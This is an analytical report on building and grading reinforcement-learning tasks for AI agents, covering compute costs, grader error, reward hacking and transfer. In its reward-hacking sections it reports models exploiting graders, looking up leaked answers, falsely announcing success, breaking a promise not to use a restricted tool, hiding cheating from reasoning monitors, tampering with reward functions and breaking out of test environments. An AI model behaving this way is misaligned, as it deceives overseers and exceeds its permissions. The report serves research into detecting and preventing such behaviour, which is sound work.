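A buyer can start checking a task with a *blind solve*, in which a second person attempts the task without seeing the author's solution. If that person succeeds, the task is possible, even if every model fails it. If the grader rejects a solution that the person can defend, the instruction or the grader needs fixing.

The next step is to run trial rollouts, which someone has to read. Mechanize requires each task to include an explanation, based on many attempts, of why leading models fail. In one fair failure, the model wrote English text directly into the pages of an application that supports several languages, ignoring how the rest of the code handled text. In an unfair one, the instruction was to push the work to "the main branch". The model copied the project and pushed to the copy's main branch, but the grader checked only the original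 and gave a zero.

The rollouts also give a pass rate. Several interviewees wanted at least 2 to 3 percent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, because a task that no attempt solves gives the algorithm nothing to reinforce. Requiring one success can exclude a solvable task, since a task with a true pass rate of 2 percent has a 27 percent chance of producing no success in 64 attempts and an 8 percent chance in 128. It can also let through an impossible task if the grader makes mistakes. If a grader wrongly accepts 1 percent of failed attempts, independently of one another, an impossible task has a 72 percent chance of "passing" at least once in 128 attempts, so the buyer should read the attempt that passed before accepting a very hard task.

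The buyer then looks at the whole collection, which should vary in difficulty. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0, 5 and 30 percent, because some of the tasks at 0 percent become learnable as the model improves. A blind solve is most useful for the tasks at 0 percent, since failed rollouts cannot show that a task is possible. Another interviewee wanted tasks that share skills, so that progress on one helps with the next.

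Before training, somebody also has to try to exploit the grader. Interviewees mentioned models that searched for a published solution or found the fix in later versions of the project's code. Repairing such faults takes many rounds. Mechanize says that quality assurance usually takes longer than any other part of making a task, partly because each round involves waiting for long attempts to finish. Mechanize combines tests with a model judge because, with tests alone, the author has to put too much detail into the instruction.

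Developers retire tasks that have become easy. One interviewee put the limit at a pass rate of around 70 percent. At that rate, eight attempts have a 94 percent chance of including both a pass and a failure, so the task is still useful. The developer retires it because the model would learn more from a harder one with the same computing power. Retirement also keeps suppliers in business, since a task that challenges this year's model may be too easy for the next.

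These checks are hard to manage in large numbers. Founders told Barber and Denain that finding experts is easier than supervising them. A researcher worried about contractors who secretly have a language model write their tasks, in which case the buyer would be paying expert rates for generated tasks.

### How much compute one task uses

Whether such care is worth the money depends partly on how much the developer will spend on computing power for each task. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) estimates this at $2,400. They wrote for Mechanize, which sells environments to leading AI developers, so they have a direct interest in persuading buyers that expensive tasks are worth it.

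Their calculation multiplies four numbers:

*compute per task* = tokens per attempt × price per token × attempts per run × number of runs

An attempt of 500,000 tokens at $15 per million costs $7.50. At that rate, 64 attempts at the task in one training run cost $480. If the developer uses the task in five experimental or final runs, the total is $2,400.

Because the formula is a product, halving any one number halves the result. The table changes one assumption at a time.

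| Assumption changed | One run | All runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | $480 | $2,400 |
| 100,000 tokens per attempt | $96 | $480 |
| 1 million tokens per attempt | $960 | $4,800 |
| $5 per million tokens | $160 | $800 |
| 16 attempts per run | $120 | $600 |
| One run | $480 | $480 |
| Ten runs | $480 | $4,800 |

In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues saw about 100,000 tokens per attempt on difficult tasks. They projected 500,000 by assuming that a fivefold yearly increase would continue for another year. That projection may be too low for the hardest tasks. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, puts the figure at more than 1 million tokens for tasks near the limit of a model's ability. Many ordinary office tasks are much shorter.

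The $15 is the price xAI charged customers for output from its model Grok 4. This is the right price to use if the developer could have sold the same computing time. If the chips would otherwise have been idle, the cost is lower, because the customer price includes a profit margin. But the calculation leaves out the cost of the virtual machines that run the software and of updating the model.

Erdil and colleagues attribute the figure of 64 attempts to DeepSeek-R1, but the main experiment in the DeepSeek-R1 paper used 16 per problem. The number of runs is a guess, and developers may also return to a task many times within one run. Pu and colleagues made 32 attempts per task before every update, which adds up to 2,240 over 70 updates, whereas the $2,400 estimate assumes 320 attempts in total.

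Ryan Greenblatt gave a lower estimate of $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He assumed 100 to 1,000 attempts, a range that includes Mechanize's 320, but at $0.10 to $1 per attempt instead of $7.50. The estimates therefore differ almost entirely because of the length and price of an attempt. Greenblatt still thought the compute would justify substantial spending on environments. He calculated that $1 billion would buy 1 million environments at $1,000 each or 100,000 at $10,000 each.

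### Whether cheap tasks waste compute

Erdil and colleagues argue that data and compute are useful only together, so a developer that spends $2,400 on compute to train on a $100 task wastes most of the $2,400. They predicted that within about a year, developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models and move away from generated tasks and low-paid contractors.

The prediction about prices was at best premature, since most tasks still cost $2,000 or less a few months later. Developers also continued to use automatic methods. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, and Alibaba used the SWE-Universe pipeline for its flagship model. Those tasks start from real code changes, so they are not wholly synthetic. CUA-Gym is harder to reconcile with Mechanize's argument, because agents generated its tasks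 and graders, and training on them still improved results on OSWorld-Verified.

The argument is weak where it treats a low price as proof of low quality. Liu and colleagues' audit of automatically built coding tasks supports Mechanize's view that bad graders harm training, since stronger tests improved it. But an automated process found and repaired many of the faults, without an engineer spending a week on each task.

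Suppose a generated task costs $20 and is sound 70 percent of the time, while a hand-built one costs $2,000 and is sound 95 percent of the time. A buyer can judge roughly which is the better purchase by comparing the cost per sound task, which is the purchase price plus the cost of compute, divided by the share of tasks that are sound.

| Compute per task | Generated, cost per sound task | Hand-built, cost per sound task |
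|---|---|---|
| $480 | $714 | $2,611 |
| $2,400 | $3,457 | $4,632 |
| $9,600 | $13,743 | $12,211 |

Under these assumptions, generated tasks are cheaper even at Mechanize's estimate of compute, and hand-built tasks become cheaper only when compute exceeds about $5,500. The argument is still right that longer attempts favor hand-built tasks, because they make each faulty task more expensive. The comparison is also biased toward generated tasks in two ways. It counts a faulty task as merely wasted, although a bad grader can teach the wrong behavior, and it assumes that every sound task teaches the same amount.

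That last assumption matters most for the strongest models. Generated collections usually keep only tasks that an existing model can sometimes solve, and many projects then train a weaker model on the stronger one's successes. The larger CUA-Gym model, for example, at best matched the model it was trained to imitate. This is good evidence that cheap tasks help a developer catch up, but weaker evidence that they can improve the best model. Mechanize's engineers look for work that the best models fail at, such as settling a design question with a simulated colleague before writing the code.

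The two methods are also becoming harder to separate. Mechanize's engineers write little code by hand and spend most of their time directing agents that write tests and analyze failed attempts. The company expects to automate more of the process as models improve, while the tasks grow complex enough to need teams of engineers.

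## Wrong scores and reward hacking

A faulty task can harm training as well as waste money. The harm depends mainly on whether the grader's errors are random or the agent can reproduce them.

### Random errors

Let *p* be the share of attempts that really complete the task, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate. The grader accepts a share 1 − FNR of the successes and a share FPR of the failures. With rewards of 1 and 0, the expected reward is the share of all attempts that the grader accepts:

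*expected reward* = *p*(1 − FNR) + (1 − *p*)FPR = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR)*p*

The factor in front of *p* is the rate at which the average reward rises with the agent's real success rate. For a perfect grader it is 1. With an FPR of 10 percent and an FNR of 30 percent it is 0.6, so a ten-point rise in real success adds only six points to the average reward. If the two rates add up to 100 percent, as with a grader that flips a coin, the factor is 0 and the average reward does not depend on whether the agent succeeds. If they add up to more than 100 percent, the factor is negative and training favors failure over success.

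As long as the factor is positive, random errors slow training without changing its direction. With *p* at 10 percent and the error rates above, the correlation between reward and real success is 0.49, compared with 1 for a perfect grader. The number of attempts an agent needs to learn the same thing grows roughly with the inverse square of that correlation, so it would need about four times as many as with a perfect grader. With an FPR of 1 percent, the correlation is 0.77 and the agent needs about 1.7 times as many as with a perfect grader.

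Wrong scores also change which attempts the agent learns from. If *p* is 10 percent and the FNR is 30 percent, 100 of 1,000 attempts succeed and the grader accepts 70 of them. With an FPR of 10 percent, it also accepts 90 of the 900 failures, so 70 of the 160 rewarded attempts, about 44 percent, are real successes. With an FPR of 1 percent, it accepts 9 failures, and the share rises to about 89 percent. The table gives this share for three levels of real success, all with an FNR of 30 percent.

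| True success rate | Genuine share, FPR 10% | Genuine share, FPR 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| 10% | 43.8% | 88.6% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 98.6% |

False positives do the most damage on hard tasks, because the grader sees many failures that it can accept by mistake. Removing every false negative helps much less. With *p* and the FPR both at 10 percent, it would raise the genuine share only from 44 to 53 percent. These error rates are close to those of the Universal Verifier.

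### Errors the agent can repeat

The calculation assumes that the grader is equally likely to pass any failed attempt, which is seldom true of real graders. An agent that has once passed a weak check by submitting an empty report can do so again.

Suppose one attempt in 1,000 uses a shortcut that the grader always accepts. The other attempts succeed 10 percent of the time, and the grader wrongly rejects 30 percent of their successes and wrongly accepts 1 percent of their failures. These attempts score 0.079 on average, while the shortcut scores 1. In a group of eight where the other seven attempts score zero, GRPO gives the shortcut an advantage of +2.65, the same as it would give a rare real success. If each update multiplies the odds of the shortcut by 1.5 and the other attempts don't improve, about half of all attempts use the shortcut after 17 updates.

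| | Before training | After 17 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that use the shortcut | 0.1% | 50% |
| Average reward | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| True success rate | 10% | 5% |
| False positive rate | 1.1% | 53% |

The average reward rises almost sevenfold while real success falls by half. The grader's false positive rate is now 53 percent even though its code hasn't changed, because the rate also depends on what the agent submits. A reviewer who read 100 failed attempts before training would have had about a 10 percent chance of seeing the shortcut.

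An agent that becomes good at the task may still take the shortcut. The grader rejects 30 percent of real successes, so even an agent that always did the work correctly would get an average reward of only 0.7. False negatives therefore make shortcuts relatively more rewarding. In the extreme case, the task is impossible, so *p* is zero and every rewarded attempt is a false positive.

Asking a judge several times and taking a vote reduces errors that vary between runs. It does little to correct errors that every run makes, as the vote among judges in the OSReward tests showed.

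### How false positives affected one agent

In *ZeroGUI*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of error by training agents with different versions of a judge. Their system needs no human labels. GPT-4o writes the tasks from screenshots, and a smaller vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, judges whether each attempt succeeded. The researchers labeled a sample of trajectories by hand to measure the judge's accuracy. They then trained a separate copy of a 7-billion-parameter agent with each version of the judge and tested it on OSWorld tasks in Chrome, Thunderbird and the VLC media player.

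| What the judge used | Precision | Recall | Trained agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots and the agent's own text | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
| All screenshots | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
| All screenshots, with a vote | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

Training with the judge that recognized the most real successes produced the worst agent. All three judges scored the same trajectories, so the figures imply that the judge in the top row accepted nearly three times as many failures as the one in the bottom row. Its main weakness was that it was sometimes misled by agent text describing a success that had not happened. In the full system, the judge scores each attempt four times and rewards it only if all four verdicts are positive.

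Yang and colleagues suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives because the agent learns what to do from a reward, but learns only one thing to avoid from a penalty. Errors may also do more harm when the agent can repeat what caused them. For example, an agent can learn to announce success, but only if the judge reads the announcement. But voting improved the agent by as much as removing the text did, so repeatable claims probably explain only part of the result. The differences are small and come from three applications, so the order of the judges is more informative than the exact gaps.

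Wrong rewards may also have made the agent overconfident. Across OSWorld, training raised its success on feasible tasks by 4.5 percentage points but its overall success by only 2.5, because the agent became worse at recognizing impossible tasks. Yang and colleagues suggest this could be due to false positives or to the judge's limited knowledge of the software, which makes impossible tasks hard to identify. They had already reduced the problem by adding impossible tasks to the training set, which raised the agent's success on such tasks in the three applications from 22.1 to 41.3 percent.

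### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

Program graders have similar problems, even on a benchmark that people have screened. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The company's o3 model had failed to solve these 138 tasks consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

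The auditors found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4 percent). In 49 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One of these tasks is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but the tests call a new function by a name that isn't in the task description, so most correct solutions fail before the tests check their behavior. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for behavior that the description left out. For example, one task requires the agent to fix three bugs in a mathematics library but describes only one of them. The remaining 7 tasks had other faults.

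The rate of 59.4 percent applies to tasks that o3 often failed, so it is weak evidence about the rest. Even if all the other tasks were sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark. This minimum is consistent with the 23 percent that two language models flagged in Aggarwal and Hu's study.

A model that relied only on the instructions would therefore find it hard to score much above 84 percent, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash has scored 91.8 percent. Models can sometimes guess what a test requires, but OpenAI also found evidence that they had memorized some of the material. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3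 Flash, each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The faults in SWE-bench Verified make it harder to tell how capable a high-scoring model is. They matter less when researchers compare two versions of the same model, as in most of the training experiments on coding tasks, because both versions were pretrained on the same text and scored with the same tests.

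### Answers left in the environment

An agent can also pass a sound test by looking up the answer, such as the developer's fix in a project's later history. NIST, the US standards institute, describes agents that searched this history while working on SWE-bench Verified. It also reports that models' performance fell by about 15 percent when Scale AI blocked access to a website that hosted answers to many benchmarks.

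SWE-bench Pro also has this problem. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a review by the coding company Cursor, which had a model examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8. The model judged that in 63 percent of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. The figure is approximate because it relies on a model's judgments, but even half that rate would make the score hard to interpret.

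A leaked answer inflates an agent's score, and in training the agent also earns a reward each time it searches for the answer and finds it. In September 2026, the Chinese company Xiaomi released about 7,000 training tasks with automatic graders alongside its MiMo-V2.6 models. *Xiaomi's affordable flagship AI leads the open models* (ClawBeat, 2026) says that the company also put strong protections against reward hacking in place during training. But *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) says that two-thirds of the released environments leaked information through the project's saved history, and links to an article on the subject by the testing company Vals AI.

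Two-thirds of the environments had the leak, but agents may not have exploited it in all of them. Xiaomi may also have blocked access to the history in its own training, in which case the risk is mainly to developers who download the tasks and train without that protection. CMLKevin and Sun plan to audit environments for Chinese developers, so they have an interest in drawing attention to such faults. They say, based on conversations with employees, that these developers assign too few people to the work, partly because project leaders want senior researchers to improve capabilities instead.

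### From reward hacking to reward-seeking

A model can exploit a grader out of habit. It may have learned to skip difficult tests, for instance, without any notion that something is scoring it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines a broader tendency, *reward-seeking*, as the degree to which a model forms a picture of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), notes that a reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it believes that good behavior scores highly.

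This makes the tendency hard to observe. If the grader rewards what the user wants, a model that aims to satisfy the user and one that aims to satisfy the grader's criteria behave the same way. Telling the model in its instructions that the grader rewards something else does not reliably distinguish them, because a capable model may recognize the test and choose whatever answer it predicts the researchers want.

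Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, which describe a world where the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. One pair of styles was two equivalent ways of building a list in Python, the list comprehension and the for-loop. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is

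*grader gap* = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate of comprehensions when users prefer them)

If the first copy writes comprehensions 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap is 50 percentage points toward the grader's preference. The documents have to say that the grader's preference conflicts with someone else's. In early trials that described only one party's preference, models often assumed that everyone else shared it, so a change of style could have been an attempt to please the user.

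To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's largest gap was toward the party it had learned to please. They also measured a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap toward the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

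They then applied the method to successive versions of o3, saved during a reinforcement learning run that targeted only capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions more often sided with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users against the leadership, or either against an invented European law. If later versions were simply better at absorbing documents, every gap should have widened.

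Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not finish the task without the tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
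|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gaps are more reliable than the individual rates. Both sets of documents made the early version keep its promise much more often, probably because they discuss honesty so much. The result also comes from one training run of an older model that had not yet received safety training, and the upward trend was stronger in some coding evaluations than in others. It is still good evidence that training for capabilities can make a model more sensitive to its grader, even when nothing in the task indicates how it is graded.

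In one test, the user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data suggested that a grader rewarded even ones. A late version of o3 reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. Højmark and colleagues picked this example because it was striking, but on tests designed to bring out reasoning about graders, the two versions of o3 they examined did it in about 30 percent of attempts and took actions aimed at the grader in about 40 percent. Anthropic's monitoring of the internal activity of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, also detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

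The evaluator METR found in August 2026 that the actions of OpenAI agents that broke out of a security evaluation seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation was scored.

### What Anthropic found in its own training

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes such problems in a commercial training run in unusual detail. In February, the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview and resumed from an earlier version of the model. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training prompts mentioned a reviewer, but the model had started writing these notes on tasks where the prompt didn't mention one. It also earned a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding more and more caveats.

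By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped changing its training environments for about a month and rebuilt the system that runs them. During that time it flagged over 10 percent of the environments in use for faults ranging from exploitable graders to broken tasks, and returned them to use only after repairing them. Some faults persisted because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms.

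Anthropic trained a large Claude model on 80 of its real environments that it knew were exploitable, to see how they would affect the model. It then tested the model in simulated security exercises, where another language model made up the results of every command. The trained model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated outside companies to score well. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not behave that way to the same degree. In tests without an obvious grader, the trained model appeared well behaved.

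The comparison with the earlier version of the same model is strong evidence that the training caused the behavior. However, all 80 environments were exploitable, and ordinary training contains far fewer exploitable environments, so the effect of a smaller share remains unknown. Anthropic suspects that flawed environments contributed to real incidents in 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests, but it does not consider them the only cause.

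Attempts outside Anthropic to produce broad misalignment through reward hacking have had mixed results. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* uses open models to repeat an earlier Anthropic experiment, because outsiders don't have the company's environments or Claude's weights. The models reliably learned to cheat on coding problems, but only some also misbehaved on unrelated tests. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to cheat without becoming broadly misaligned.

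The effect also differs between families of models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* built coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable grader and trained models on some of those kinds. OpenAI's open models then exploited unfamiliar kinds more often whether or not they were asked to, while Alibaba's Qwen models did so only when asked. Training on wrong rewards can clearly teach a model to look for loopholes in general, but the model and its other training seem to determine whether it does so unprompted.

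### Remedies

Repairing the task is the only remedy that removes the reward for cheating at its source. Its benefits are also the best measured. In Liu and colleagues' experiment on coding tasks, agents trained with stronger tests did better. But repair is never complete, and Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some real faults. Repair should cover impossible tasks as well as exploitable ones. Anthropic names environments that cannot be solved without cheating as a disproportionately large cause of misbehavior. This fits the calculation above, because only cheating earns a reward on such tasks.

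Developers can also hide the tests, as SWE-bench does, so that the agent cannot write code that works only for those tests. This works only if the agent has no other way to get the answer. According to Rogero, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite. Hidden tests also make unfair requirements worse, because an agent that cannot see the tests has no honest way to find out which function name they require.

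Loopholes remain even when the grader's author is kept away from the solution, as in CUA-Gym, and closing one during training sometimes leads the agent to another. Rogero reports that after Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain ways of reaching a project's published code, agents tried other commands to get around the block. Any command that worked would have earned the same reward, so the developer has to keep watching after each fix.

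Instructions alone do not reliably prevent cheating. Rogero reproduces METR's results from 2025 for a model that cheated in 80 percent of its attempts at one task. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80 percent. When asked to use only the methods the task's designer had probably intended, the model cheated in 95 percent of its attempts.

In *inoculation prompting*, developers tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is allowed. The model can then learn to treat the exploit as permitted, which makes the model less likely to generalize from it to deception or sabotage. Anthropic found that the method reduced this wider misbehavior, but researchers do not fully understand why, and the misbehavior can return in some contexts. The method also does not improve the skill the task was meant to teach, since the exploit still earns the reward.

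To catch faults that nobody anticipated, a second model can monitor the agent's actions and its written reasoning, where the agent often states openly that it is about to cheat. But if the developer lowers the reward whenever the monitor flags the reasoning, the agent may learn to hide its reasoning and continue cheating, as OpenAI researchers found in an experiment that Rogero cites. Many developers therefore try to avoid basing any of the reward on the reasoning.

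That separation can fail by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's chains of thought to the reward function. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. After such an error, reasoning that shows no sign of cheating is weaker evidence that a model is not cheating. Anthropic says that its rebuilt system includes safeguards against repeating the error.

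By the end of 2026, there were signs that these efforts were working. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a December report which found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Earlier comparisons were mixed. Rogero cites two in which more capable models generally cheated more, each with one company's models as an exception, and a third in which they cheated less. The improvement is consistent with Anthropic's September assessment of its security incidents. Anthropic found that its recent models were less prone to the biased reasoning behind those incidents, and gave updated training environments as the likely reason.

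Less cheating is good for users whatever the cause, but a model that cheats less may have stopped looking for loopholes, or it may have learned that evaluators now penalize using them. The late version of o3 broke its promise in only 9 percent of attempts when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. That figure alone would have made it seem more trustworthy than the early version, although its honesty depended far more on what it thought would score well. Anthropic's own checks before release had not revealed behavior as serious as that in the security incidents.

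## What training carries over to other tasks

When Anthropic trained a model on exploitable environments, the model carried its bad habits into new situations. Developers hope that useful skills spread in the same way, because they cannot build training tasks for every program and every job. The more the new work differs from the training tasks, the further a skill has to spread. The table uses the example of an agent that has practiced on expense reports in one spreadsheet program.

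| Distance from training | Example |
|---|---|
| New tasks in a known application | A sales forecast in the same program |
| A new application | An expense report in unfamiliar accounting software |
| A new kind of work | Repairing a bug in a website's code |
| Work without a clear check | Advising a manager on which expenses to cut |

### What a sound test needs

A test of transfer has to use environments that were absent from training. Developers often test on tasks set aside from their own collection, but Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* that this is weak evidence because the set-aside tasks share tools, templates and grader quirks with the training tasks. An agent that has only learned those quirks does well on both. The team's agent gained 17.5 percentage points on 40 set-aside tasks but only 2.8 to 9.6 points on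 five outside benchmarks.

The trained and untrained models also have to run under the same conditions, including the same *harness*, the program that gives a model its tools, prompts and control loop. Even scores from the same harness may not be comparable. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, ran the model Kimi K2.7 Code on the benchmark DeepSWE and got 26.5 percent, while the public leaderboard listed 31.0 percent for the same model and harness. A developer who compares a new model with a published score could therefore see a gain or loss of several points that training did not cause.

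Training involves chance, so careful researchers repeat it with several random seeds. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained one of their models twice, and the two versions differed by up to 2.1 points on eight benchmarks and by 4.0 on a ninth. Many reported transfer gains are no larger than these differences, and most of them come from a single training run.

Finally, the test tasks must not have leaked. Comparing them with the training tasks does not catch answers the model may have read during pretraining, as with SWE-bench Verified, or may look up during the test.

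### New tasks and new applications

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model in one of five text environments at a time and tested it in all five. The environments were the simulated store WebShop, the household simulation ALFWorld, the trivia search task SearchQA, the grid world BabyAI and a crafting game. Skills carried over easily to other tasks in the same environment, but much less to other environments. Training on only the easier WebShop tasks raised the score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5. On average, the model gained 41 points in the environment where it had trained and 3.4 points in the others.

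That small average combines large gains and large losses. Practice on SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, apparently because the model learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole instruction into the search box. Practice in BabyAI lowered the score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues believe the model came to depend on this list, which WebShop does not provide. CUA-Gym's gains were smaller on WebArena's unfamiliar sites than on desktop software similar to the training software.

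If little carries over to a new application, a developer can train the agent in that application. *Autonomous Continual Learning of Computer-Use Agents for Environment Adaptation* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents ACuRL, a method that does this without human-written tasks. The agent first explores the software and looks through real documents collected from the web. GPT-5 uses recordings of both to write 256 tasks, and a model judge scores the agent's attempts. After each round of training, GPT-5 writes harder versions of the tasks the agent has mastered and splits those it still fails into smaller ones.

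The researchers used this method to train a separate copy of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an agent that works from screenshots, in each of six applications. The first three are LibreOffice programs, and the last two are scientific programs that the agent had probably never seen. The table shows success rates after three rounds.

| Application | Before | After training in it | Average change in the other five |
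|---|---|---|---|
| Impress (slides) | 31.1% | 40.7% | +3.1 points |
| Calc (spreadsheets) | 6.5% | 9.0% | +1.3 points |
| Writer (documents) | 10.8% | 15.6% | +3.2 points |
| Thunderbird (email) | 35.5% | 57.8% | +2.4 points |
| KAlgebra (mathematics) | 10.8% | 28.0% | +2.0 points |
| Celestia (astronomy) | 17.2% | 24.2% | +5.2 points |

Program graders from existing benchmarks produced these scores, so the agent had not simply learned to satisfy the judge used in training. Xue and colleagues describe the gains as 4 to 22 percent, but the gain in Calc was only 2.5 points. They repeated each test three times, which reduces noise from testing but not from training.

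Training in one application usually did not reduce success in others. Across the 30 pairings of a training application with a different test application, success rose in 22, fell in 7 and stayed the same in one. The largest fall was 4.1 points, in Celestia after training in Calc.

The losses were greater when one agent learned several applications in turn. Its success rate in Impress was 40.7 percent after training there, 36.7 percent after further training in KAlgebra, and 33.9 percent after Calc. In Calc, it ended at 6.6 percent, almost where it started. Xue and colleagues say that their method avoids catastrophic forgetting. No score collapsed, and this agent had the best average across all six applications, but it lost about 7 of the 9.6 points it had gained in Impress. Xi and colleagues saw less forgetting in their text environments. When their model trained on the crafting game after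 WebShop, its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3.

### From 1,700 coding tasks to six benchmarks

Surge AI ran the most ambitious test of transfer within coding, using training tasks it had built. Surge sells such tasks, so it has an interest in showing that a small, carefully made collection is worth buying.

Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 1,000 tasks that required changing a real codebase and 700 that required producing a result in a command-line environment. Experts wrote each task with a detailed list of requirements and hidden checks. The reward for an attempt was the share of checks on the requested work that it passed, or zero if it broke any test of existing behavior.

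The researchers trained the model using GSPO, with eight attempts per task, about one pass through the collection, and no imitation stage. They updated only a small set of added weights, then tested the final model on six outside benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Main difference from training | Before | After | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | Similar format | 60.1% | 64.8% | 4.7 (−0.2 to 9.7) |
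| DeepSWE | 113 | Larger features | 31.0% | 43.4% | 12.4 (−0.2 to 24.4) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | Different harness | 67.4% | 82.0% | 14.6 (1.8 to 26.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | Harder tasks, open internet | 1.4% | 12.1% | 10.7 (2.5 to 20.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | Revised version of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 7.6 (0.6 to 16.5) |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | Projects lasting hours, different harness | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 (−3.2 to 42.3) |

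Three of the intervals include zero, and the largest gain, on SWE-Marathon, is four more tasks. The pooled results are stronger, with a gain of 7.0 points (interval 3.0 to 11.0) when the last two Terminal-Bench versions are counted only once. The "before" scores for DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1 are public figures, but even without those two benchmarks, a pooled improvement this large would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time if the models were equally good.

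Surge collected its tasks before DeepSWE, SWE-Marathon and the two newest Terminal-Bench versions came out, so it could not have chosen them to match those tests. The results are therefore good evidence that the trained model is better than the original at unfamiliar coding tasks, including some much longer ones. They are weaker evidence of how much a second run would improve the model, because there was only one training run. All six benchmarks involve coding or command-line work, so they don't test whether the skill carries over to other kinds of work.

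Mehta and colleagues argue that the model learned "a way of finishing work" more than knowledge of particular subjects. Part of their evidence is that the original model's failed attempts were often close to correct. It failed 83 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks in Surge's own run, but the median failed attempt passed 86 percent of the tests for the requested feature, and 84 percent of the failures broke none of the existing behavior that the tests covered.

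They also read pairs of attempts in which the original model failed and the trained one succeeded, and found four recurring differences:

- **Requirements.** One task listed 20 requirements. The original model built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place, which failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model passed all 137.
- **Testing.** A programming-language task required default values in both named and unnamed functions. The original model supported only unnamed functions and tested only those. The trained model began with the named example in the instruction.
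- **Existing behavior.** Asked to stop a website's layout from shifting while keeping its visible elements, the original model deleted two components. The trained model listed what had to stay before it began editing.
- **Independent checks.** On a physics simulation in two dimensions, the original model assumed that one dimension was enough and tested its solver with data built on the same assumption. The trained model worked out a two-dimensional case with a known answer and used it to find an instability.

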